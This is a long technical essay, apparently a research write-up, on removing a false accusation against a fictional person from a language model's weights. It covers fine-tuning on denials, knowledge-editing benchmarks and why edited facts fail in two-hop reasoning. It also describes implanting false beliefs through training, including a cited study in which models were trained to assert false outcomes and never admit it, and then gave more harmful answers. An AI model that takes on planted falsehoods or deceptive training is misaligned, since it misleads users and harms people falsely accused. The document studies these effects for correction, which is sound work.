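The first text trains the model to predict "convicted" after "Nora Veld was". The model could learn to make this prediction only when a warning comes first, but making the accusation more likely everywhere would reduce the loss just as well. In the second text, "not" follows "was". The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making "not" more likely leaves less probability for "convicted".

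The 7% in the table came from a denial about an invented person, Brennan Holloway. After training on documents that denied he was a dentist, the model answered open questions about him correctly, but it still often chose "dentist" to fill a gap in a sentence about his job. The denials had still linked his name to dentistry. When the researchers left words about dentistry out of the loss, much as SDF leaves out the tag, the rate fell to 1.6%. An editor could do the same with "theft" in sentences that deny Veld's guilt.

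Putting "not" in the sentence works for this kind of fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the word "not" itself, but Liu and colleagues found that it doesn't work for locate-and-edit. They also tested negated sentences after affirmative edits, such as one that made English the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux. After these edits, made with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 completed sentences ending in "is not" with the new answer 73.1% of the time.

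### Why models drift back to the claim

The researchers who discovered Negation Neglect think models have a built-in tendency to treat the content of training documents as true. To test this, they trained the smaller Qwen model in two phases on the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they combined documents full of warnings with 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to predict the documents without believing the claim. In the second phase, they continued training on the documents alone, and the model's belief in the eruption quickly increased.

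The model predicted new documents of the same kind equally well whether or not it believed the claim, but ordinary training still led it away from disbelief. The researchers call this explanation partial because they don't know where the tendency comes from.

In replies to the study, several readers asked why models describe Harry Potter as fictional if such labels have no effect on them. One suggested that ordinary training mixes false claims with many true statements about the same subject, so a model that learned to repeat the false claim everywhere would predict the true statements badly. Fine-tuning on a single false story leaves out the true statements that would counteract the claim. Another reader wondered whether LoRA caused the results. The researchers got similar results at different LoRA ranks, up to 64, but haven't settled whether training all the weights would change the outcome.

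In one follow-up experiment, warnings seemed to work better when they attributed the story to a known fiction writer or quoted an expert who called it false. Its author later concluded that the differences came largely from the phrasing, and that the model had probably learned to reject that one claim. The experiment tested no other claims, so it couldn't show whether the model had learned to respect warnings in general.

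Changing the training instead of the text has worked better. Researchers trained a separate module that modifies the gradients during fine-tuning so that the model learns the documents' content as fiction. Models recognised the claims as fictional about 9% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on documents labelled as fiction, and about 91% of the time with the module, even though the documents then had no label. The module must be trained once for each base model, which would be a lot of work for one correction.

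### When the model already believes the accusation

The models in these experiments didn't believe the claims beforehand, whereas the model in Veld's case already answers that she is a convicted thief. The rise from 2.5% to 88.6% therefore doesn't show how a labelled accusation would affect that model. If it already gives "convicted" a probability of 90% after "Nora Veld was", the word adds only about 0.1 to the loss, and training on it changes little. The labelled text might not strengthen the belief much, but I see no reason to expect it to remove the belief.

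There is better evidence that SDF can replace a belief a model already holds. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) chose 12 recent events for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true outcome, then trained it on a false one. A model wrote two sets of training answers for each event. It wrote one set under instructions to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false, and the other after reading a coherent account of a world where the false outcome had happened. Neither set included the instructions or the account.

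Both sets taught the models to state the false outcome. But the researchers often still found the true outcome in the models' hidden states after training on the first set, while the second set had usually replaced it. For 11 of the 12 events, models trained on the first set also gave more harmful or otherwise concerning answers to unrelated questions. These models were trained on falsehoods, but training on a correction is much the same when a model has already learned the opposite. Documents about Veld should therefore describe what happened at Harbour Fund, and not tell the model what to answer about her.

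*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports the closest test of a real correction. The researchers trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then asked yes-or-no questions such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities. In a game the models never saw in training, a program with a fixed rule used seven of these answers to choose the capital from eight cards. This tested whether the false fact affected decisions that depended on it. When the researchers trained the models on the truth, the direct answers recovered but the decisions did not. The corrections were short true statements rather than varied documents, so the result raises more doubt about simple replacement than about SDF.

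Tian and Rizoiu also studied Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 that said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit deliberately. When models were trained on the posts, 15 of their 36 answers about the fires included the claim of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. The researchers also varied the number and the wording separately, and found that the misleading wording still led to the claim when the number was corrected to 24.

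Nobody seems to have published a test of denials on a model that already believes the false claim. The nearest result is one that a Negation Neglect coauthor described informally, from memory. When half the training documents asserted a claim and half denied it in the same sentence that mentioned it, belief in the more absurd claims ended near zero. This suggests that such denials can counteract false documents, at least when the claim is absurd and the model learns both sides at once. It doesn't show that they would remove belief in a plausible accusation that the model learned long ago.

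Removing the claim without replacing it is also unreliable. Unlearning methods train a model to stop producing certain information. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), which studied claims that included findings from retracted papers, reports that existing methods mainly suppressed the specific texts used in training and had limited effect on paraphrases. A model treated this way might stop repeating one sentence about Veld's conviction but still produce the accusation in other words.

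### Replacing the accusation in practice

Most of the documents should state that Brandt was convicted and that Veld reported the theft. A smaller number should directly deny that Veld was convicted, since naming Brandt doesn't by itself clear her, and each denial should be in the same sentence as the accusation. Nobody has established the best proportion, so an editor would have to try several and test the results.

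The editor should also exclude documents that quote the old accusation in full, even to refute it. This rules out some of the most obvious sources, such as the original complaint, a newspaper's retraction notice or a log of the model's false answers with a warning at the top. The editor can still use these sources after rewriting them so that every sentence about Veld is true when read alone.

Some false accusations have no real culprit to name instead. The murders attributed to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, for example, never happened, so naming another killer would also be false. The replacement would have to be an accurate account of Holmen's own life, using details he consents to, and a few sentences stating that he has not killed anyone.

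## Testing whether entailed claims changed

The list of claims that must change, shift or stay can serve as a test of any editing method. Most researchers follow two 2023 benchmarks, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, in building and scoring such tests. Both benchmarks have faults that could also spoil a test about Nora Veld.

### How RippleEdits gets its questions

RippleEdits is the benchmark of Cohen and colleagues, who defined the six kinds of related fact. They took its edits from Wikidata in three subsets:

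- Recent: 2,000 true facts that editors had added or changed in the 250 days after July 2022, too late for the models to have learned them.
- Random: 1,000 facts about subjects ranging from obscure to well known.
- Popular: 1,000 facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022.

This makes 4,000 edits, although the paper's abstract gives the total as 5,000.

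Recent facts serve as edits unchanged. For the other two subsets, a program replaces the true object with a false one of the same type, taken from another triple with the same relation. For example, the capital of France might become London. The program then collects nearby triples from Wikidata and applies handwritten rules to determine which answers should change. Handwritten templates turn the triples into phrases for the model to complete, such as "The date of birth of Prince is". Each edit has an average of 19 to 27 test questions, depending on the subset. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 questions by hand and found that all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical.

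### Two filters before scoring

A wrong answer after an edit can have several causes, so Cohen and colleagues filter the edits and questions before scoring. They drop every edit after which the model doesn't give the new object when asked directly. They also drop questions that depend on facts the model couldn't already state. For example, if an edit gives someone a new mother, a question about the person's new siblings is fair only if the model could already name that woman's other children.

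The filters remove many questions. In GPT-2 XL, an average of 853 of the 2,000 recent edits succeeded, and only 29% of the test questions were usable. For GPT-3, 94% of the questions about popular subjects were usable. Each model is therefore tested on its own set of questions, so comparing scores between models is risky.

Small studies can run short of test questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right. It started with 100 edits from the popular subset, but only nine remained for one model and eight for the other when it compared two versions of an editing method on logical generalisation. Both versions scored 33% on the first model and 50% on the second, but with so few edits, a single one could have changed either score by more than ten percentage points.

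The second filter needs a small change for a real correction. Keeping only the questions that the unedited model answered correctly would remove nearly every entailed claim about Veld, because the old answers were false. The editor should instead check that the model knows the other facts a question depends on, such as that Jonas is her brother. The editor should also report failed edits. They provide no evidence about ripple effects, but a failed correction is worse for Veld than one that leaves related claims unchanged.

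### The 2023 results

For each question, Cohen and colleagues let the model write up to 20 tokens and counted the answer as correct if it contained any accepted name for the right object. They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to adjust the gradients from fine-tuning. The average scores of these weight-editing methods across the six kinds of question ranged from 38% to 66%.

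Accuracy varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of entailed claim. It was at least 86.8% in every test of other names for the subject. On logical generalisation, ROME with GPT-J scored 53.8% on the random subset but only 5.5% on the popular one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because they are connected to so many other facts. With GPT-2, MEND did better than ROME on logical generalisation (39.1% compared with 26.5%) but much worse on questions that require another fact about the edited object (17.0% compared with 37.9%).

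Cohen and colleagues got the best overall results with in-context editing, which puts "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. It beat ROME by an average of 29 points with LLaMA 7B and by more than 10 with the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX. The models must therefore have already stored many of the other facts they needed and been able to combine them with the new one. An editor can use the same comparison for Veld. If the model answers a question correctly with the correction in the prompt but not after the edit, the problem lies in the edit.

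In-context editing isn't always the best method, though. In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that it scored only 26.1% on the popular subset with GPT-J, compared with 48.4% for ROME. Adding worked examples to the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning steps and the answer, raised GPT-J's score to 47.5%, about level with ROME. On MQuAKE's invented edits, the same examples raised Vicuna 7B's score from 20.6% to 87.3%. This last result should be treated with some caution, because the examples came from MQuAKE by default and so closely resembled the test questions.

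All of these models are old, and all are small except GPT-3, which Cohen and colleagues tested only with in-context editing. So the scores are better evidence about which kinds of question are hard than about how well editing works today.

### Wrong answers of different kinds

Cohen and colleagues also read 200 wrong answers for each of several combinations of model and method and sorted the answers into three types. "No effect" means the model still gave the old answer. "Abstaining" means it wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery". "Noise" covers other wrong answers and unrelated text.

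| Model and method | No effect | Abstaining | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2, in-context editing | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| LLaMA, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA, in-context editing | 11% | 71% | 18% |

Most failures were new errors or refusals to answer, rather than the old answer. The ordinary accuracy score counts them all the same, but their effects on the person differ greatly. Suppose someone asks the edited model whether Nora Veld went to prison. "Yes, for a year" repeats the accusation. "It is unknown" is wrong but does much less harm. "She was imprisoned for tax fraud" would count as noise, but it is a new false accusation. A test for Veld should therefore record what the model wrote as well as whether it was right.

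### MQuAKE and longer chains

*MQuAKE* (2023) focuses on questions that link two, three or four facts, where one or more edits change the correct answer. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, for example, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the British prime minister. The MQuAKE-CF part of the benchmark uses invented edits, and MQuAKE-T uses real changes over time.

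In MQuAKE-CF, each chain comes with one question worded three ways, and the model gets credit if it answers any of the three correctly. Even with this lenient scoring, GPT-J answered only 18.1% of the questions correctly after ROME edits and 12.3% after MEMIT edits, according to *RIPPLECOT*.

*MQuAKE* also introduced a baseline called MeLLo, which stores the new facts in a separate memory and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model breaks each question into simpler ones and answers them in turn. After each answer, the software retrieves the most relevant fact from memory, and if that fact contradicts the answer, the model uses the stored fact instead.

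How well this works depends on the model and on how many edits the memory holds. *RIPPLECOT*, by Zhao and colleagues, reports that MeLLo with GPT-3 scored 68.7% when the memory held the edits for one test case and 41.2% when it held those for 3,000. With GPT-J, the corresponding scores were 20.3% and 9.8%. A company could store Veld's correction this way, but the accusation would remain in the model's weights.

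### Scoring a test for Veld

Suppose the editor writes 18 questions about the theft and drops three because the model doesn't know where Paul Brandt studied. The edited model's answers to the other 15 are:

| Kind of question | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who was convicted of the Harbour Fund theft? | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Other name | What was Eleonora J. Veld's role in the theft case? | 3 of 3 (100%) |
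| Two-hop | In which city was the person convicted of the Harbour Fund theft born? | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| All | | 10 of 15 (67%) |

The two-hop score of 29% suggests that the edit seldom changed answers that depend on the new fact. Although the pooled score of 67% suggests that the correction mostly worked, only the two-hop score is evidence of whether the edit changed more than the fact itself.

The pooled score also depends on how many easy questions the editor wrote. Ten more direct questions, all answered correctly, would raise it to 80% without any change in the model. Averaging the scores for the three kinds of question instead, as Cohen and colleagues do with their six, gives 76%, because the three questions about her other name then count as much as the seven two-hop questions. In *EchoEdit*, Shi, Huang and colleagues combine the RippleEdits criteria into a weighted average, which can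 hide a weak result in the same way. Reporting each kind separately is safer.

Seven questions are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If we treat them as a random sample, two correct answers out of seven give a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 64%. The editor could narrow this range by writing more two-hop questions, ideally with different second facts.

When a two-hop question fails, the editor needs to know which step went wrong. He et al. separately score a reworded question about the edited fact, a question about the unedited fact, and the two-hop question that combines them. For the example in the table, the editor would ask who was convicted, then where Paul Brandt was born, then the combined question. If the model answered the birthplace question correctly before the edit but no longer does, the edit has damaged its recall of an unedited fact. If both single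 answers are right and the combined one is wrong, the model can recall the two facts but isn't combining them.

A model can also reach the right answer from the old belief. If Brandt and Veld had both been born in Utrecht, for example, the model could reason from the old accusation and still name the right city. For models that write out their steps, *PokeMQA* (2023) proposes hop-wise accuracy, which gives credit only if every intermediate answer is correct. For models that don't, the editor can choose questions for which the old and new beliefs lead to different answers.

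### Scores on newer models

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested more recent models and divided the two-hop questions by where the edited fact comes in the chain. The difference is easy to see in two questions about the theft:

"Who was convicted of the theft from the fund that Tomas Lind directs?"

"In which city was the person convicted of the Harbour Fund theft born?"

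The answer to the question about Lind's fund is "Paul Brandt", the name that the edit trained the model to produce. In the question about the birthplace, Brandt is only an intermediate step, and the model has to recall another fact about him.

Of the 300 two-hop cases from MQuAKE in Shi's main test of Qwen2.5 7B, 241 ended in the edited object itself. After plain fine-tuning, models answered 81% to 89% of such questions correctly. Shi also tested 213 harder questions, in which the edited object was only the bridge to the answer, and all three models got 30% after plain fine-tuning. The standard MQuAKE score mixes the two kinds, so Qwen2.5 still scored 71% with fine-tuning. The invented scores for Veld follow much the same pattern. If both of her correct two-hop answers came from questions that end in "Paul Brandt" or "reporting auditor", the model has not yet used the correction to infer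 anything new.

Scores on the 213 harder questions were:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE, Shi's method | 71% | 62% | 63% |

Before any edit, the models correctly answered only about half of the questions from their own knowledge without writing out any reasoning. A fair target for an edited model is therefore closer to 50% than to 100%. For Veld, the editor could ask the same kinds of questions about a similar person whom the model describes correctly, and compare the scores.

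CaKE, which trains a model on puzzles that use the new fact, did no better here than plain fine-tuning. This weakens the earlier case for CaKE, which was based on its higher scores on MQuAKE as a whole. Shi attributes CaKE's gains entirely to questions whose answer was already in the training text. LEGIBLE, which adds a term to fine-tuning that changes how the model represents the bridge, did better than the unedited models did with their original facts.

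AlphaEdit came close to the unedited models, but only because these questions name the subject of the edit. A separate comparison covered edits to the second fact in the chain, where the question never names the edit's subject. There, AlphaEdit answered 6% to 12% of questions correctly, and LEGIBLE answered 73% to 94%.

Scores rose somewhat with a larger model. On the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, plain fine-tuning reached 38%, CaKE 42% and LEGIBLE 78%. RippleEdits questions that continue from the edited object to another fact gave nearly the same result as MQuAKE, with 26% to 30% for plain fine-tuning and 49% to 63% for LEGIBLE.

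Huang and colleagues also published new RippleEdits scores in 2026, using all 839 edits in their version of the popular subset. With Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation and 58.2% on other names for the subject, and their own joint method scored 72.1% and 73.3%. They gave every method the related facts to edit in directly, made the edits one batch after another, and included failed edits in the scores. The 2023 test was run differently, so comparing the two sets of scores can't show whether editors have got better at logical consequences or worse at names.

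These models are all small compared with the leading ones of 2026, and only the companies that own the leading models can edit their weights. The scores show that the gap between direct and two-hop questions has persisted across several generations of small models, but its size in the largest models is still unknown.

### Invented edits, wrong labels and lenient scoring

Most benchmark edits replace a true fact with a false one, including those in MQuAKE-CF and CounterFact and half of those in RippleEdits. The other half of RippleEdits adds recent facts to models that had no old answer. Veld's case differs from both because the model has to replace a falsehood with the truth.

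It probably matters whether an edit replaces a false claim with a true one or the reverse. A model that learned the capital of France from thousands of texts has also learned many facts that fit Paris and not London. Such related facts support a true correction, at least where the model knows them. This is consistent with the much higher scores that Gao and colleagues and Yao and colleagues got with realistic edits.

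MQuAKE also contains many wrong labels. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in 998 of the 3,000 cases researchers most often use, the expected answers are contradicted by edits from other cases. This affects any method that keeps all the edits in one memory, because the model may correctly retrieve an edit from another case and be marked wrong for using it. In *MQuAKE-Remastered*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues audited the whole dataset and found errors affecting up to 76% of its questions and labels. They published a corrected version and observed that many methods had exploited peculiarities of the original.

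Scores also rise when a test feeds the model the correct answer token by token, a practice that *The Mirage of Model Editing* criticises. Suppose the right answer is "reporting auditor". An edited model that would have begun with "convicted" may well continue with "auditor" once the test supplies "reporting". A real user won't supply the correct tokens, so the editor should test the model by letting it write its whole answer unaided.

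When a model answers in free text, RippleEdits and MQuAKE both give credit if the right name appears anywhere in the answer, so "Paul Brandt and Nora Veld were both convicted" counts as a correct answer to the question of who stole the money. Shi also tried a stricter score, which requires the answer in the first clause and rejects any output that names the old answer or the bridge. Plain fine-tuning's score fell from 30% to 11–21%, and LEGIBLE's from 62–71% to 45–53%. The unedited models' scores also fell, to 30–37%, so part of the drop comes from the rule itself. Rejecting any answer that repeats the old claim is the right rule when that claim is an accusation against a real person.

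Some training text contains the answers to test questions. For 31 of Shi's 213 questions, the edit or its paraphrases already included the answer, as when a question was about a continent and the text had a phrase like "which Asian country". Without those questions, plain fine-tuning scored only 20% to 22%. An editor who has trained a model on thousands of documents about Veld should search them for every test answer before trusting the result.

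### Correcting errors that models really make

A better test of correction starts with a model's own mistakes. HalluEditBench (2025) uses verified hallucinations, which are false answers that models have given. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to longer chains of reasoning. Its benchmark, TRACK, has 500 questions each on general facts, computer code and mathematics.

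The general questions resemble MQuAKE's but concern the real world as of September 2025. One example is "Where was the spouse of the current British prime minister born?" For each question, the researchers list the facts it requires, four on average, and ask the model about each fact ten times. They count a fact as unknown if the model's most frequent answer is wrong. They then supply the unknown facts, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning, and ask the full question.

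The percentages of general questions with a correct final answer were:

| Model | Nothing supplied | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1% | 90.9% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.8% | 91.6% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.8% | 93.7% | Not tested |

When the facts were in the prompt, the Qwen models and GPT-4.1 mini could usually reason from them over several steps, while the Llama model barely improved. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the smallest Qwen model did far better than the largest Llama model tested.

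Fine-tuning on the same true facts had almost no effect. This counts against the idea that real corrections always spread more easily than invented ones. But Feng and colleagues kept the same questions throughout and didn't remove cases in which fine-tuning had failed to teach the fact, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model failed to learn a fact or learned it without changing related answers. The first RippleEdits filter makes this distinction.

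Feng and colleagues also checked whether the written reasoning supported every fact the question needed. GPT-4.1 mini gave the right final answer to 93.7% of the general questions, but gave both a right answer and fully supported reasoning for only 70.8%. Some answers were correct by luck. For example, a model might reason from a former president and still give the right birthplace for the current president's spouse, because both presidents' spouses came from the same place. When the reasoning went wrong at one fact, it usually went wrong at later ones too.

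A model can use all the right facts and still give a wrong answer. On the coding questions, the reasoning model o4-mini used every required fact correctly in 77.0% of cases, but it both did this and produced a working program in only 40.6%. Questions about a person rarely need that much further work, and on the general questions there was almost no drop between using the facts correctly and also reaching the right answer.

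Adding other people's corrections to the prompt made the task harder for some models. When the prompt contained the missing facts for 500 questions instead of one, the share of right answers with supported reasoning fell from 83.6% to 22.2% for the smallest Qwen model and from 77.7% to 51.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one. For GPT-4.1 mini it stayed at 70.8%. When the larger Qwen model used longer reasoning, its score still fell, from 73.6% to 11.2%. A company that wanted to handle complaints by adding corrections to the prompt would need either a capable model or software that retrieves only the corrections relevant to each question.

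### Working back to the old claim

The tests described so far check whether a model can infer the consequences of a new fact. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) instead tests whether the old fact can still be deduced from the edited model's other answers. In its main example, an edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. The model may give the new school when asked directly, but if it still answers that Harry belongs to Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts, a user can recover the old fact in a few questions.

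To find such routes, Baser and colleagues ask the unedited model about the fact and have it reason step by step. They turn its reasoning into triples, ask the model about those in turn, and join the results into a network. Human experts remove errors and add links that the model left out. The researchers then turn each path of up to five steps from the subject to the old object into a series of questions in which one answer leads to the next. The resulting dataset has 1,406 samples. In a case study of AlphaEdit, the old fact was still recoverable in more than 80% of samples. Across five methods and three models, the researchers found that methods struggled to suppress the old fact without disturbing related knowledge that should have stayed.

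Some of this leakage occurs because the edits are invented. An edit that moves Harry Potter to another school conflicts with the true fact that he is in Gryffindor, and that fact has no sensible replacement. When a correction is true, any set of claims that implies the original accusation must include at least one false claim. Suppose the model answers that Nora Veld left accounting after her release from prison, and that she had been in prison over money missing from Harbour Fund. A user can then infer the conviction without asking about it. Both claims are false, so both belong on the list of claims that must change.

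The same procedure can therefore find false claims that the editor didn't think of. Before making the edit, the editor would ask the model to explain step by step what Veld did in the theft case, and collect every claim in its answer. Baser and colleagues' experts discard triples that don't match known facts, but an editor correcting an accusation should keep the false ones, because each could lead the model back to the conviction.

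## Finding why an edited fact is stated but not used

In the invented test for Nora Veld, the edited model always named Paul Brandt when asked who was convicted of the Harbour Fund theft, but it answered only two of seven two-hop questions correctly. Before trying another editing method, the editor should find out why the model failed the other five. Some two-hop failures are unrelated to the edit. For the rest, researchers have proposed competing explanations, which would require different repairs.

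### Ruling out simpler causes

One of the failed questions is "In which city was the person convicted of the Harbour Fund theft born?" Suppose the right answer is Breda, Brandt's birthplace. Brandt is then the bridge, the unstated entity that links the two facts. As in the scoring example, the editor first asks for each fact alone, which rules out a failed edit or a missing second fact. If both answers are right, two more checks help:

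1. Ask a shortened question, such as "In which city was the convicted person born?" If the model still answers "Breda", it can reach that answer without using the new fact.
2. Ask the unedited model the full question. Its answers made Veld the thief, so the consistent answer is her birthplace, Utrecht. If it didn't give that answer, it had trouble combining such facts before anyone edited it.

The shortened questions come from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024). They asked models to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. If a model also gave "Yoko Ono" for the shortened prompt, "The spouse of Imagine is", they dropped the question, because the model might associate the song directly with her.

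Comparing the edited models with the unedited ones shows how much of the failure the edit caused. In Shi's tests, edited models recalled the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, and the unedited models knew 86% to 91% of the second facts. Qwen2.5 7B answered about half of the chains correctly before the edit. It still answered 37% of those correctly after plain fine-tuning and 32% after CaKE, which adds practice puzzles, so the edits broke most of the chains that used to work.

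### The two-hop curse

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) demonstrate the problem most clearly in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, using facts that no model could have seen before. They invented 693 sets of three names, with two facts linking the names in each set. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all the single facts, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. To give the models many examples of combining two facts, they also trained them on two-hop questions about 450 of the sets, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The answers to these questions appeared both with and without written reasoning. The researchers then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 sets.

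The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the right city no higher probability than a city taken from another question. The researchers called this failure the two-hop curse.

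Balesni and colleagues tried two changes to the training, and neither helped. In one, they trained the first fact into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, so that the model would reach them in the right order. They reasoned that if layer order were the only problem, facts spread at random would already be in the right order about half the time. In the other, they added a loss term that rewarded the model for representing the bridge, "Hay", while it processed the question. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

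The models did better when the two facts appeared together, either in one training document or in the prompt. Accuracy fell back to chance when facts about ten other sets separated them in the training document. An editor could therefore put Brandt's conviction and his birthplace in the same document. But Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on both facts together teaches the model a direct link from Russ to Showing. If so, this approach would add one more memorised answer without making the new fact generally usable.

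Correcting a fact about a real person usually resembles a milder version of the experiment, in which the researchers taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact, such as that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model had already learned the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, in its original training. Without written reasoning, it averaged about 20% accuracy on the two-hop questions. This is well above chance, but poor given that the model knew about 65% of the second facts. If the model already knows where Brandt was born, Veld's editor should expect a similar result. If the editor also has to teach the birthplace, in separate documents, the full curse may apply.

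### What written reasoning solves

Writing out the steps turns one two-hop question into two direct ones. Once the model has written "The person convicted was Paul Brandt", it can process the name like any other name in a prompt and no longer has to connect the two steps inside its hidden states.

Written reasoning can help, but its effect depends on the model and the task. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on obscure biomedical facts and then asked questions that linked two of them. Written reasoning raised accuracy from 7.8% to 13.2% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and from 12.4% to 39.0% for the 7B version. But when the task was to find the one entity that two facts had in common, such as a protein that carries two given drugs, written reasoning lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 77.4% to 39.8%.

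Writing out the reasoning steps can also help methods that keep new facts outside the ordinary weights. *EngramEdit* (2026), which stores updates in a separate memory inside the model, reports that each written step can activate the updated entry for the fact it mentions. The benefit extended to chains of four facts.

Reasoning models, which produce a long written chain before every answer, might seem to make the problem disappear. The evidence so far points the other way. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, edited a small one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with several methods. They also tested SCR, which leaves the weights alone and puts relevant stored facts in the prompt. The scores after single edits were:

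| Method | Direct question | Questions that depend on the new fact |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 4% |
| ROME | 36% | 18% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 9% |
| SCR | 85% | 42% |

The questions in the last column cover other names and reversed relations as well as reasoning. Low scores on the direct question show that the problem starts before the second hop. Ren and colleagues found that an edit could make the model produce the right next token, but its reasoning often returned to the outdated fact. Sometimes the model made up a plausible explanation to reconcile the old and new facts, and sometimes it strayed from the question. AlphaEdit averaged 24% after many edits, compared with 35% on an ordinary Llama model of the same size.

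For Veld, such a chain could begin with Brandt's conviction and then state, as if from memory, that the auditor went to prison. A test that checks only the final answer might miss this. *CRANE* (2026), which covers reasoning models that handle images as well as text, argues that standard tests overlook such failures because they never inspect the reasoning. This is another reason to score every written step, as *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* does. Its tests also put the edited fact at different positions in the chain.

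Written reasoning also helps only if the model brings up the corrected fact. If a user asks whether Veld would make a good treasurer without mentioning Harbour Fund, the model may reason at length about her character and never write down who was convicted. The old association can then still influence the answer. This is a reason to find out why the model fails to use the corrected fact when it doesn't write it out.

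### Too little practice

Several editing methods, including CaKE and the one from Gao and colleagues, assume that the model hasn't learned to reason with the new fact. If the assumption is right, Veld's editor needs more examples of reasoning about the theft.

Experiments on very small models give this view some support. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer models from scratch on 40,000 invented facts written in symbols, and on two-hop questions that left out 5% of those facts. The models eventually answered new two-hop questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in the two-hop training. With still more training, they also did well when only the first fact had been left out, but they stayed near chance whenever the second had been.

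Zhang and colleagues traced this to how the model's layers divide the work. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output token. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge, and the upper layers must then combine it with the second relation, which training on single facts never requires them to do. To check this, they used a simple linear formula to predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5. It worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions.

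To fix this, they ran the same layers twice, so that the layers that recall a fact from a name could also recall one from a bridge. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was missing from two-hop training, and to 84% when both were. On sentences built from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%. But running layers twice changes the model's design, and someone correcting a finished model has to work with the existing one.

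Lack of practice is a weaker explanation for large, finished models. Balesni and colleagues trained models on hundreds of worked two-hop answers, but the models still couldn't combine the other facts without writing out the steps. On Shi's harder questions, CaKE gave no clear advantage over plain fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues' kind of training scored 34% to 38%, compared with 30% for plain fine-tuning, but this was still well below the unedited models' scores.

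The small models also fail where large ones succeed. The question "What was the role of Jonas Veld's sister in the theft case?" requires a model to identify the sister first and then recall the edited fact about her. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a model would fail unless it had practised using that fact in the second step. Shi's fine-tuned models usually answered such questions correctly, though the answer is the phrase that the edit trained them to produce.

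### A bridge that appears too late

According to He and colleagues, some failures after ROME edits occur because the model identifies the bridge only after the layers that supply the second fact, a pattern called "hopping too late". Biran and colleagues had earlier found this pattern in unedited models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

To see when the bridge appears, they copied the hidden state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" into a separate prompt that makes the model briefly describe what the state represents. If the model then described John Lennon, the state contained the bridge. They found the bridge this way in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the full question correctly. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at about layer 9 when the model answered correctly and at about layer 12 when it didn't. The final answer appeared later, at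 the end of the prompt.

They then reran the questions that a model had got wrong. They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. For 32% to 66% of these questions, some choice of layers produced the right answer. The model already had both facts in every case, so it had failed to combine them.

These percentages are generous, because the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 pairs. In a control for a similar experiment, Dai and colleagues patched in a state from an unrelated fact, and accuracy on Qwen2.5 7B still rose from 12.4% to 19.4%. Disturbing the model can therefore correct some answers by itself.

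Late resolution describes many failures well, but it doesn't explain what a fine-tuned fact lacks. Balesni and colleagues put the facts into layers in the right order, but their models still failed.

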